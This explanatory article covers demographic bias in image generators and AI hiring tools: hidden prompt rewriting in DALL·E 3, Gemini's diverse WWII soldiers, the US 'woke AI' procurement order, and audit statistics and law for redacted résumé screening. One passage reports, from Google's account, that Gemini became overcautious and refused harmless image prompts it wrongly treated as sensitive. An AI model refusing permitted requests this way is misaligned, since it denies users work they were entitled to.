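If a user leaves out a person's race or sex, the developer can add one before the prompt reaches the image generator. OpenAI documented this practice for DALL·E 3 in 2023 and may already have been doing it with DALL·E 2 the year before. Both models are now retired, with OpenAI having set the date as 12 May 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's new image model reasons before it draws* (2026). They remain useful examples because OpenAI published a good deal about how they handled depictions of people.

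### How the rewriting worked

In July 2022, OpenAI announced in *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* that it had changed how the model handles prompts that describe a person without giving race or gender, such as "firefighter". After the change, users were 12 times as likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds. OpenAI gave only this ratio, which means that at most about 8% of users said so before the change. The share could have risen from 8% to 96%, or only from 1% to 12%.

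OpenAI wrote only that the technique worked "at the system level". According to NBC News' *No quick fix*, users suspected that the system was adding words to their prompts without their knowledge. One of them, Woolf, described the rumoured method as randomly attaching "male" or "female", or "Black", "Asian" or "Caucasian".

The effect of such a method is easy to calculate. Suppose that a model draws women in a share *d* of its pictures of firefighters when the prompt leaves sex open. The system adds a sex to a share *r* of the prompts and picks "female" half the time, and the model always complies. The share of women is then

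*r* × ½ + (1 − *r*) × *d*.

If *d* is 10%, rewriting every prompt gives 50% women, and rewriting half of them gives 30%. Rewriting does not change the model, so a prompt the system fails to rewrite still produces women only 10% of the time.

OpenAI explained that GPT-4, the language model behind ChatGPT, rewrote prompts for DALL·E 3. Following OpenAI's instructions, it expanded short requests into detailed descriptions and was supposed to fill in any attributes of people that the requests left open. OpenAI tuned the instructions this way because the people in pictures from an early trial tended to be white, young and female.

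OpenAI also tried having a second language model rewrite the prompt again, and scored each set-up on how often it handled prompts as OpenAI wanted. The original instructions with no second rewrite scored 60.8. Tuning the instructions raised the score to 64.0, and adding a second rewrite by a specially trained GPT-3.5 raised it to 77.1. OpenAI released the version that scored 64.0 because the second rewrite made the system slower and more complex, so users got about a fifth of the measured improvement.

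The rewriting sometimes added people where none belonged. In one of OpenAI's examples, it added a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman with freckles to a scene about tiny potato kings in a palace of golden potatoes. Adding a single word could also change other parts of the image. When the description of an old man reading a newspaper in a park included "Japanese", the blurred park behind him changed too. Attributes could also spread from one person to another. When a prompt called a guitarist Asian but didn't specify the race of the violinist beside him, the violinist looked Asian too, though the word "African" did not have this effect.

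### A dinner with Martin Häusling

Kayser-Bril (2024), in *Image Generators Are Trying to Hide Their Biases*, showed what the rewritten prompts looked like. Kayser-Bril works for AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated systems, and was testing how image generators depict politicians before that year's European elections. The test covered every candidate from Germany's main democratic parties. Four prompts about each candidate, in English and German, described scenes such as a speech to a crowd, without mentioning sex. DALL·E 3, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion XL produced 8,700 images.

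Programmers who used DALL·E 3 through its API could see the rewritten prompts. A German sentence about Hannah Neumann giving a speech became an English one about "a blonde female politician". A seven-word prompt about Martin Häusling having dinner with staff became a paragraph that described him as a middle-aged Caucasian man in business casual clothes and seated him with a Hispanic man, a South Asian man, a Black woman and a Middle Eastern woman, "presumably his team members". The dinner is very diverse by head count, with one white person in five, but the white man is the boss and the others work for him, much as John tutored Maria in the stories from 2023.

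People who used DALL·E 3 through the ordinary interface did not see the rewritten prompts, and even programmers could overlook them. In *Why is Dalle3 API prompt re-write is overly focused on ethnicity?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a programmer described discovering the rewriting by accident and asked OpenAI to disclose it so that customers could decide whether they wanted it.

The full title of Kayser-Bril's article adds that the companies' efforts make the biases worse. The evidence is good that OpenAI hid the rewriting from ordinary users, but it doesn't show that rewriting increased bias. Kayser-Bril declined to count how often each group appeared, saying that age, gender and race are difficult to judge from pictures and that software would compound the problem. Kayser-Bril's impression was that female politicians were young, white and thin, while male ones were often in their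 fifties, with a beard and a large chin. This may well be right, but showing that rewriting made the biases worse would require comparing these pictures with ones made without it.

The article's only before-and-after example suggests an improvement. Kayser-Bril writes that DALL·E could not draw a dark-skinned doctor with light-skinned child patients in mid-2023 but could a few months later. Even this example is doubtful, because an earlier AlgorithmWatch article, *Some image generators produce more problematic stereotypes than others*, attributes the failed attempt to Midjourney.

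*Rendering misrepresentation* (Baum and Villasenor, 2024) gives better evidence that rewriting can conceal a default. Baum and Villasenor tested DALL·E 3 in the same months and read its rewritten prompts. When they requested "a group of rich people", the rewritten prompt called the group diverse, and slightly fewer than half of 20 images showed people with a range of skin tones. When they requested just "rich people", the rewritten prompt did not mention diversity, and the images generally lacked it. They also requested "a successful person" 20 times. The rewritten prompts added details such as a tailored suit and an office with a skyline view, but no race, sex or age, and all 20 images appeared to show a young white man.

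In terms of the formula, *r* was high for groups and close to zero for this kind of prompt about one person. An auditor who tried only groups would have thought DALL·E 3 fairly balanced. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) later reported figures that fit this pattern. For prompts about one person, such as "a doctor", DALL·E 3 drew men 86% of the time and white people 90% of the time. For groups, the figures were 61% and 81%. In these tests, the chat model wrote the prompts for DALL·E 3, but OpenAI does not state what instructions about diversity it was giving the chat model by then.

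### Asking for diversity

Users can also request diversity in their own prompts. In *Prompting Away Stereotypes?*, Raza, Powers and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of this in five image generators, using five occupations: CEO, nurse, software engineer, teacher and athlete. For each occupation and generator, they collected ten images from a neutral prompt, such as "A CEO in an office", and ten from a prompt that also contained explicit diversity instructions. Human annotators labelled the roughly 500 images by sex and as Asian, Black or white.

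The averages over the five occupations were:

| Generator | Women, neutral | Women, diversity prompt | White, neutral | White, diversity prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 64% | 72% | 4% | 16% |
| Imagen 4.0 | 58% | 84% | 66% | 8% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 57% | 60% | 76% | 42% |
| Stable Diffusion XL Turbo | 40% | 78% | 66% | 0% |
| Grok-2 Image | 40% | 82% | 68% | 8% |

Mentioning diversity in the prompt had a large effect in most generators, and often overcorrected. Across all five, the share of women rose from 52% to 75%, and the share of white people fell from 56% to 15%. Stable Diffusion XL Turbo stopped drawing white people entirely. Grok-2 Image went from drawing only male CEOs and software engineers to drawing only female ones.

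The neutral images averaged 52% women, but nearly all the nurses and teachers were women and most of the software engineers were men. A better measure of balance is how far each combination of generator and occupation was from an even split. The average distance was 37 percentage points with both neutral and diversity prompts. The diversity instruction broke one stereotype by raising the share of women among software engineers from 12% to 73%, but in several cases it replaced an all-male set of images with an all-female one.

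One likely reason is that a picture of a single person can't be diverse. A generator given the same instruction to show diversity each time can follow it only by drawing someone it associates with diversity, and it may do so every time. Adding "male" or "female" at random avoids this, because the random choice provides the variety and each prompt describes something one picture can show.

With only ten images per combination, a single result such as 30% women is imprecise, though chance is very unlikely to explain a change from 0% to 100%. Raza and colleagues also note that they used only three racial categories, two sexes and five jobs.

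DALL·E 3 is the exception in the table, with neutral prompts producing 4% white people and 84% Asian people. OpenAI's own tests of the same model found 90% white people and 7% East Asian. Raza and colleagues used the API, where Kayser-Bril had seen ethnicities added to prompts, so their neutral prompts may have been changed before they reached the model. The prompts and labelling also differed, so rewriting may not fully explain the gap.

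### Gemini's German soldiers

Google had the same aim as OpenAI, and its failure was much more public. In early February 2024 it added an image generator to its chatbot, Gemini. Users soon showed that it drew racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War. About three weeks after the launch, Google paused Gemini's ability to generate images of people. Its co-founder Sergey Brin said "we definitely messed up" (quoted in Baum and Villasenor).

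In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Google senior vice president Raghavan (2024) wrote that the company had tuned Gemini's image generation to show a range of people because its users live all over the world. Raghavan reasoned that someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog probably doesn't want to see only one ethnicity. But the tuning did not account for prompts that clearly should not produce a range. Over time, the model also became much more cautious than Google had intended and refused some harmless prompts because it treated them as sensitive. Raghavan added that Google had not wanted Gemini to refuse to draw any particular group, and that a request for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should produce that image.

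Raghavan did not explain what the tuning involved. It could have been extra training, hidden words in the prompt, or both, so the episode is weak evidence against prompt rewriting in particular. But it is strong evidence that developers shouldn't decide what to diversify just by checking whether the prompt mentions a race. "A German soldier in 1943" doesn't mention one, but the army and the date are proxies for race, and the user expects the generator to use them. An employer may have good reason to delete such clues to make a fair hiring decision, but an illustrator of a history book needs them.

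The problem is clearest in historical images, but it also affects others. Baum and Villasenor give the example of street scenes in Reykjavik and Tokyo, where a realistic picture would reflect who lives in each city. A generator that added the same mix of people to both would get both wrong, though less offensively than with the soldiers.

### The order on "woke AI"

Elon Musk was among the critics who called Google "woke", as Morris (2024) reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch*. Musk also accused the company of "racist, anti-civilisational programming", according to Eastern Mirror (2024), and an Indian minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, raised a possible breach of Indian law. Seventeen months later, the US government made the "woke" complaint part of its procurement policy.

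On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). At the signing, he said that Americans "do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models" (Axios, *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars*, 2025). The order allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Its preamble cites an unnamed model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings, and another that refused to produce images celebrating the achievements of white people. The order classes "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" as part of "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI), which it calls a destructive ideology.

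The order bars developers from deliberately building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's output unless those judgments are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". Vendors can comply by disclosing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. If officials treated a prompt-rewriting rule such as DALL·E 3's as ideological, the developer could breach the order by hiding it but might comply by publishing it.

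Even when developers don't add attributes to prompts, they choose the guidance setting, the raters and the method for making faster copies of the model, and each of these choices can change who appears in a picture. This weakens the distinction that supporters of the order can draw between a developer who makes a political choice by changing the race of the people in a picture and an unmodified model that only reflects its data. If a model draws white people for 96% of prompts such as "a person", this is partly a result of its developer's decisions, even if nobody intended it.

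The government has applied the order mainly by asking vendors for documentation. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) is a memo from the director of the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies. Under the memo, vendors must supply at least a usage policy, a summary document such as a system card, guidance for users, and a way to report outputs that violate the principles. Agencies that want more can request the system prompt and the results of bias tests. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the memo lapses after two years unless the office extends it. The order covers models that generate text, so agencies need to apply the memo to image generators only "where practicable".

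Agencies have taken different approaches. The Department of Energy issued instructions to its contracting staff in May 2026 in *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026). The General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for much of the government, softened its contract clause after companies objected. According to Will (2026) in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the clause that took effect on 19 October mostly dropped the phrase "unbiased AI principles", along with a ban on embedding partisan judgments. Contractors must make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factually, and must report any significant change that makes outputs more biased within seven days. The government can still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content". The day after the clause took effect, the Pentagon sent its purchasing staff template contract language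 based on the original principles and reminded them that compliance is mandatory, according to Harper (2026) in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*.

The order and Vought's memo set no demographic targets for the people an image generator depicts. An agency that buys a generator to illustrate its brochures could cite either document to object to a hidden diversity rule, but couldn't use them to decide how many of the doctors in its pictures should be women.

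### What OpenAI publishes now

OpenAI's March 2025 addendum on GPT-4o's built-in image generator is its fullest recent statement on how to depict people whose attributes a prompt doesn't specify. OpenAI wrote that it wanted the model to fill in missing details to suit the context and to show a range of possibilities instead of only the most common group. It added that its data do not imply a single correct balance. It eventually wants the default to depend on where the user is. Users can also specify attributes themselves or change their personal settings.

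The new model was more varied than DALL·E 3, though still far from balanced. For prompts about one person, it drew men 79% of the time and white people 67% of the time. When OpenAI ran each prompt 20 times, only 46% of the prompts about one person produced both men and women.

OpenAI also tested for Gemini's mistake. It used prompts such as "The founding fathers", where history or the wording determines who should appear, and measured how often the people in the images matched. DALL·E 3 scored 92% and the new model 97%. The new model also produced more varied people when the prompt left this open, which suggests that developers can increase variety without losing accuracy. However, OpenAI chose the prompts itself, and most errors that users care about are less obvious than a Black Founding Father.

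OpenAI's more recent documents contain nothing similar. The *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, published in April, and the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), published in September, both report how well safeguards stop images that break OpenAI's rules. Neither gives figures or a policy on whom the models draw when a prompt leaves race or sex open. The omission matters more now because Images 2.0 has a "thinking" mode that can search the web and reason about "a basic prompt" before it draws.

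Outside tests can't fully replace these figures. In January 2026, Balestri's software labelled 97% of the faces from GPT Image 1.5 as white, compared with the 67% OpenAI reported for the earlier GPT-4o generator. The default may have become less diverse, or the two tests may have used different prompts and labelling. OpenAI could settle this by repeating its own test on the newer model.

### Rewrite, ask or retrain

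Hidden rewriting gives a developer the most precise control. If the system adds "female" to half the prompts for a doctor and "male" to the other half, about half the doctors will be women, whatever the model's default. The developer can change that share within a day and at little cost. But when the rule misses a prompt, the model falls back on its default, as it did with "a successful person". A rule that applies too widely adds people to images that don't call for them, such as a kingdom of potatoes.

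Hiding the rewritten prompt makes these errors harder to correct, because a user who gets an unexpected picture can't tell whether the model or the rewriting caused it. The main argument for hiding it is that most people don't want to read a paragraph of text before they see the picture. A button that reveals the rewritten prompt would address that concern and help a vendor meet the American order's disclosure requirement.

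A system can avoid guessing attributes by asking the user. If someone requests an image of a doctor for a hospital leaflet, the system could ask which country the leaflet is for, or whether the doctor should be a man or a woman. The user often knows things the system can't, and someone who wants historical soldiers can say so. A question would also make users notice an attribute they had left out without thinking.

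Asking users which attributes they want takes time, and people who have no preference must invent one or leave the choice to the system, which then needs a default anyway. When software sends thousands of prompts automatically, nobody is there to answer. Some users will choose the stereotype. The wording of the question also matters, because the results of Raza and colleagues suggest that a user who just ticks "diverse" may get ten women in a row. For a set of pictures, it would be better to ask what mix the user wants and then draw each person's attributes at random from that mix. OpenAI currently lets users specify attributes but doesn't ask them to, which helps only those who already know that the default is skewed.

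Retraining on different data changes the model's default, so it can also work for phrases that no rewriting rule anticipated. Before training DALL·E 2, OpenAI filtered out sexual and violent images, which removed more pictures of women than of men. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI aims to make DALL-E safer but runs into unexpected side effects*, the filter shifted the frequency of the words "woman" and "man" by 14% and 6%, respectively. OpenAI then gave more weight to the remaining images of the kinds that the filter had thinned out, and the shifts fell to about 1%. This restored the balance of the original web data, including whatever skew was already there. OpenAI said in 2025 that it would go further by adding more diverse examples to the last stage of training.

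Retraining is slower and more expensive than rewriting, and users can't switch it off. It can also go wrong in the same way, since Google's "tuning" of Gemini may have been training of this kind. GPT-4o's results are encouraging on historical accuracy, but they also show that a considerable skew can remain. Retraining is also harder to inspect. A developer can publish a rewritten prompt for users to read, but outsiders can learn how a retrained model depicts "a doctor" only by generating many pictures and counting who appears in them.

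## How can an auditor tell less bias from hidden bias?

An auditor can count the people in a generator's pictures, but bias in a redacted hiring prompt is harder to detect. Once the filter has deleted the names, the swap test compares two identical prompts, so the true difference is zero whatever the model does with the rest of the résumé. If the model rejects everyone who mentions a women's chess club, it rejects both copies of the résumé, and the auditor finds no bias.

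Measured results differ slightly from zero because of noise in the scores. In the Japanese experiment by Hoffstedde and colleagues, the differences in score between identical redacted prompts had a standard deviation of 0.572 points. Over 25 pairs, chance alone could put the average difference anywhere between about −0.22 and 0.22, a range that includes the bias of 0.16 they had measured with the names visible. An auditor with few résumés could therefore mistake noise for bias. With many résumés, the average would be close to zero, but only because the prompts are identical.

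The test still confirms that the filter caught the name, but an auditor can check that more easily, without the model, by comparing the two prompts character by character. Running identical prompts also measures how much the model's output varies by chance, which the auditor needs to know before interpreting any other comparison.

### Half of the gap

Suppose an employer has 1,000 applicants in each of two groups. With names in the prompt, the model shortlists 300 people from group 1 and 220 from group 2. Without names, it shortlists 280 and 240. The gap has fallen from 8 percentage points to 4, which is a real improvement, but an auditor who tests for bias by swapping names would report no gap, because the prompt no longer includes them.

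The employer would also pass a common American check. Federal guidelines from 1978 generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Group 2's rate was 73% of group 1's before the deletion and is 86% afterwards.

Chance matters here too. For selection rates *p₁* and *p₂* in groups of *n* people each, the 95% margin of error on the gap is roughly

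1.96 × √[(*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)) / *n*].

For the 4-point gap, this gives a margin of 3.8 points, so the true gap could be almost nothing or nearly 8 points. If it really is 4 points, an audit of this size would fail to detect it almost half the time. Detecting it four times out of five would take about 1,900 applicants in each group. With 100 in each group, the margin is 12 points, so a small employer that finds no clear gap still can't rule out a large one.

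The reduction from 8 points to 4 is easier to establish because the model evaluated the same people twice. If 60 people in group 1 lost their places and 40 gained one, and the reverse happened in group 2, the reduction is 4 points with a margin of error of 2.8 points.

### Do qualifications explain the rest?

The groups may differ in how well they meet the requirements of the job. To check, the auditor sorts applicants by qualification and compares the groups within each level. The two invented cases below both produce the totals of 280 and 240:

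| | Group 1 shortlisted | Group 2 shortlisted |
|---|---|---|
| Case A, qualified | 264 of 600 (44%) | 220 of 500 (44%) |
| Case A, not qualified | 16 of 400 (4%) | 20 of 500 (4%) |
| Case B, qualified | 264 of 600 (44%) | 224 of 600 (37%) |
| Case B, not qualified | 16 of 400 (4%) | 16 of 400 (4%) |

In case A, the model treats equally qualified people alike, and the gap exists only because more people in group 1 are qualified. In case B, the groups are equally qualified, but a qualified member of group 2 is about 7 points less likely to reach the shortlist. A single figure for the unexplained gap is

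Σ *w*(*q*) × [P(shortlist | group 1, *q*) − P(shortlist | group 2, *q*)],

where *q* is the level of qualification and *w*(*q*) is the share of all applicants at that level. It is zero in case A and 4 points in case B.

The measure of qualification has to come from outside the model, for example from a licence, a work sample or graders who don't know the applicant's group. Adjusting for the model's own scores would make any gap it produced look justified. A biased measure can also hide bias, as when adjusting for years of unbroken employment hides a penalty for parental leave. If a chatbot wrote the résumés and gave women shorter careers, as GPT-4o mini did in the experiment by Guilbeault and colleagues, adjusting for experience would treat an invented difference as a real one. An audit can also overstate bias, since group 1 might have more of some relevant skill that nobody measured.

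### What to measure after redaction

To check for hidden bias, an auditor needs the employer to keep protected attributes out of the prompt but still have them on file. Wang and colleagues, in their survey of fairness with incomplete demographic records, distinguish deliberately excluding an attribute from a decision from not having it at all. Applicants can state their sex or ethnicity on a separate form, which the employer stores under a random number and matches to the model's decisions only afterwards. Some applicants will decline to answer. Wang and colleagues mention people who hide their gender when applying for jobs dominated by the other sex because they fear discrimination. If those people are also the most likely to face it, an audit that leaves them out will understate the bias, so the auditor should also report outcomes for people who did not answer.

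The auditor can next measure recoverability, or how well an applicant's group can be guessed from the redacted text. One way is to ask the screening model to guess. Another is to train a classifier on redacted résumés and test it on people it has not seen, which may reveal traces that the model would not detect unprompted. Accuracy is a poor measure of these guesses, because if 90% of applicants are men, a program that always answers "man" is 90% accurate. It is better to take pairs of one man and one woman and count how often the guesser rates the man as more likely to be a man, since chance gives 50% whatever the mix of applicants.

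An auditor can learn which details reveal the group by deleting them in every combination. The Singapore résumés of Tan and colleagues have four kinds of detail, so there are only 16 combinations. The results show where to redact further, but they do not show unfairness.

The auditor should then measure group gaps with the employer's own prompt and cut-off, but the gaps alone are not enough. In the scoring task set by Tan and colleagues, all versions of a résumé should have tied for the top score, but on average a group's versions reached it for only about 30% of jobs, a much larger shortfall than the gap between groups. Scores varied a good deal with details irrelevant to the job, and only a small part of that variation was between groups. An audit that reported only the group gap would miss this arbitrary variation, which still deprives individuals of interviews.

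When the prompt asked for a short reason before the score, their models' average gap rose from 6.3 to 7.2 points, though some models improved. An audit that doesn't ask for explanations therefore doesn't cover a tool that does. Auditors should also count refusals, since an applicant the model refuses to score is unlikely to be shortlisted.

The last measurement replaces the swap test. The auditor makes proxy-only variants of each résumé, changing the clubs, languages or volunteering that survive redaction and keeping the work history the same. The classifier can suggest which details to change, because it learned which words distinguish the groups. Suppose the auditor writes 500 redacted résumés in two versions, one with details typical of group 1 and one with details typical of group 2. The model reaches different decisions on 35 of them, favouring the group 1 version 25 times and the group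 2 version 10 times. Noise alone would produce a split this uneven only about 2% of the time. The net effect is 15 résumés in 500, or 3 percentage points, in favour of group 1. Proxies could account for most of the 4-point gap if these details are about as common and as obvious in real applications.

The auditor has to read these results together:

| Group gap after redaction | Proxy-only variants | Likeliest explanation |
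|---|---|---|
| Close to zero | No difference | The deletion removed the bias |
| Close to zero | Difference | Proxies cancel out, or few real résumés contain them |
| Only between people with different qualifications | No difference | Qualifications account for it, if the measure is fair |
| Between equally qualified people | Difference | Bias operates through proxies |
| Between equally qualified people | No difference | The variants missed a proxy, or the groups differ in something unmeasured |

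### Sixteen pictures

Generated people don't report their own demographics, so the auditor instead samples the model's default output and states, before counting, which benchmark the result should match. Small samples often mislead. If 10% of the people a model generates have dark skin, the chance that *n* independent images include none is 0.9ⁿ, which is 18.5% for 16 images. Getting the chance below 5% takes 29 images, or 299 if the true share is 1%.

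The same arithmetic limits what an auditor can conclude when a sample includes nobody from a group. If none appear in *n* images, the group's true share could still be as high as about 3/*n*. For 16 images the exact figure is 17%. Balestri's software labelled none of Gemini's 1,600 faces as Black, which puts the share below about 0.2% if the labels are right.

These figures assume that each image is an independent draw. Suppose that a product rewrites the user's prompt once, specifies the person's appearance, and makes four images from the result. Sixteen images made in four such batches count as only four draws, so the chance of seeing no dark-skinned people rises to 66%. Auditors should request images one at a time and, where the developer allows it, save the rewritten prompts.

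Pooling results from several models can hide biases in opposite directions, as Balestri's combined figure for women did. An employer can make the same mistake by pooling results for different jobs, if the model favours men for finance posts and women for nursing posts.

Pooling can also create a gap. Suppose a model shortlists 40% of all warehouse applicants and 10% of all office applicants, whatever their group. If 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 2 apply to the warehouse, the overall rates are 34% and 16%. Auditors should therefore report each model and job separately but expect some false alarms. Among 20 jobs with no bias, there is a 64% chance that at least one shows a gap at the usual 5% significance threshold.

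### Holding an attribute in order to test for it

To measure a gap between groups, someone must hold the attribute that the employer deleted. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives extra protection to "special categories" of personal data, which include race, religion, health and sexual orientation but not sex or age. A European employer can therefore compare men with women under the ordinary privacy rules, but needs a specific exemption to compare ethnic groups.

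Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act of 2024 created an exemption that let providers of high-risk AI systems, the companies that develop them, process special-category data where this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. High-risk systems include many used in hiring. The exemption did not cover deployers, the organisations that use the systems. An employer that bought a screening tool and added its own name filter could not rely on Article 10(5) to check what the filter had done.

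On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed a wider exemption for processing sensitive personal data to detect bias, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Legal basis for processing special categories of personal data for bias detection*, but the law did not change that year. In January 2026, the EU's data-protection authorities asked lawmakers to keep the requirement that such processing be strictly necessary (National Law Review, 2026). The later compromise restored that standard, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

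The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) then deleted Article 10(5) and replaced it with Article 4a, which covers deployers and AI systems that are not high-risk. Its preamble explains that a deployer's actions can also cause bias. According to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI* (2026), the changes took effect on 27 July.

Article 4a sets six conditions. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, must be inadequate for the purpose. The organisation must limit reuse of the data and protect them with measures such as pseudonyms. It must control and document who has access, and must not pass the data to other parties. It must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. It must also record why it needed the data.

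These conditions affect how an employer runs the audit. Proxy-only variants are synthetic data, so an employer would be wise to try them first. They can't measure the gap among real applicants, which is a good argument for needing the real records. The ban on access by other parties could make it hard to give the file to an outside auditor. Because of the deletion rule, an employer who wants to compare results from year to year should save the totals.

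Article 4a allows testing but doesn't require it. Providers of high-risk systems have a separate duty to look for bias, but the high-risk rules for employment apply only from 2 December 2027, according to DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

### American law on treatment and impact

Under Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bars employment discrimination, deleting race from a prompt helps an employer answer a claim of disparate treatment, but not one of disparate impact. In a disparate-impact case, the worker traditionally had to show that a specific practice caused a significant statistical disparity, and the employer then had to show that the practice served a legitimate business purpose. The worker could still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative, as Knappenberger (2026) explains in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*.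 That possibility gives an employer a reason to look for the 4-point gap.

President Trump's administration is trying to end most such claims. His Executive Order 14281 of April 2025 calls the theory unconstitutional and directs agencies to change their rules accordingly. An order generally doesn't change the law, and the courts have the final say, as the law firm Baker Donelson points out in *Disparate Impact Liability Is Top of Mind*. Agencies have acted on it all the same:

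| Area | Change |
|---|---|
| Recipients of federal funds | The Justice Department removed disparate-impact liability from its rules on 10 December 2025, and the health department did so on 24 July 2026 |
| Credit | The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau dropped its "effects test" from 21 July 2026 |
| Employment | A Justice Department opinion of 9 June 2026 called the hiring guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) unconstitutional |

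The dates for federal funds come from Ogletree Deakins' *Justice Department Erases Disparate Impact Liability From Title VI Enforcement Regulations* and LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026). On credit, Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) warns that courts may not accept the CFPB's reading of the law.

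According to Knappenberger, the opinion on employment would limit liability to practices that reflect "a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination". An employer that deleted every name could cite the deletion as evidence of good intentions, and the remaining gap would matter much less. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has also sent the White House a proposal to withdraw decades-old hiring guidelines. These are probably the 1978 guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule.

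Title VII has not changed and still includes the disparate impact provisions that Congress added in 1991. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, argues that those provisions still cover AI screening. Burrows chaired the EEOC before its policy changed and is a committed opponent of the change, but the argument follows the text of the statute. Applicants can still sue, even if federal agencies no longer do so on their behalf.

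Keeping applicants' race in a separate file is not disparate treatment, but making decisions based on it can be. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against New Haven, which had thrown out a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than Black ones. The Court held that the city needed strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact case if it had used the results. An employer that finds a gap and deletes a proxy because it hurts one racial group runs a similar risk.

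A pending case could increase that risk. Parents in Montgomery County, Maryland, say the school district designed a race-neutral admissions policy to reduce the share of Asian American pupils at its selective middle schools. Lower courts dismissed the case because those pupils were not under-represented relative to their share of applicants. The Supreme Court will decide whether such plaintiffs must show disproportionate harm to prove intentional discrimination, according to *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (Balingit, 2026). The case concerns public schools, so its effect on private employers is uncertain. For now, an employer's easiest defence for deleting a proxy is that the proxy predicts nothing about the job, a reason that doesn't depend on anyone's race.

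Employers may also lose a practical reason to record race and sex. The EEOC wants to end a 60-year-old requirement that tens of thousands of companies report the demographic makeup of their workforce each year, according to ABC News' *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (2026). Those reports cover employees, so they would not reveal a gap among applicants. But a company that stops collecting this data on its staff may be less inclined to collect it from applicants.

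### Guessing race from a surname and an address

An auditor without records can estimate them. A common American method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines what a surname and a neighbourhood suggest about a person's race *g*:

P(*g* | surname, area) ∝ P(*g* | surname) × P(area | *g*).

Suppose there are only two groups, and 30% of people with the applicant's surname are Black and 70% are white. The applicant's neighbourhood contains 0.06% of the country's Black population and 0.02% of its white population. Multiplying the surname and neighbourhood figures for each group gives 0.3 × 0.06 = 0.018 and 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.014, so the estimated probability that the applicant is Black is 0.018/0.032, or about 56%. The formula assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated within each race.

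Wang and colleagues warn that a weak or wrong link between such estimates and the real attribute can make a model's bias look smaller or larger than it is. For example, if the estimates put a random 20% of each group in the wrong group, the invented employer's apparent rates are 27.2% and 24.8%, and its gap shrinks from 4 points to 2.4.

Now suppose that the errors depend on where people live. The method wrongly assigns 200 members of group 2 to group 1 because they live in richer areas. The model shortlists 88 of them and 152 of the other 800. The estimated group 1 now has 1,200 people, of whom 368 (30.7%) are shortlisted, compared with 19% of the estimated group 2. The measured gap is 11.7 points, nearly three times the real one. This kind of error is likely when the model responds to signs of wealth, because the group estimates and the model's decisions then depend on related clues.

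An auditor could ask a random sample of applicants for their actual race, which would show how often the estimates are wrong and whether the errors are related to better or worse outcomes. In the case with 20% random errors, dividing the measured gap by 0.6 recovers the true 4 points. No such simple correction works when the errors vary with the applicant's address, so the auditor then has to rely on the applicants who reported their race.

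Some methods don't use demographic groups. Wang and colleagues describe one family, named after the philosopher John Rawls, that looks for the people a system treats worst and tries to improve their outcomes. They caution that these may mostly be people the system has misclassified, rather than members of a disadvantaged community. Finding qualified applicants whom a model wrongly rejects would help those applicants, but an auditor still wouldn't know whether they shared a race or sex.
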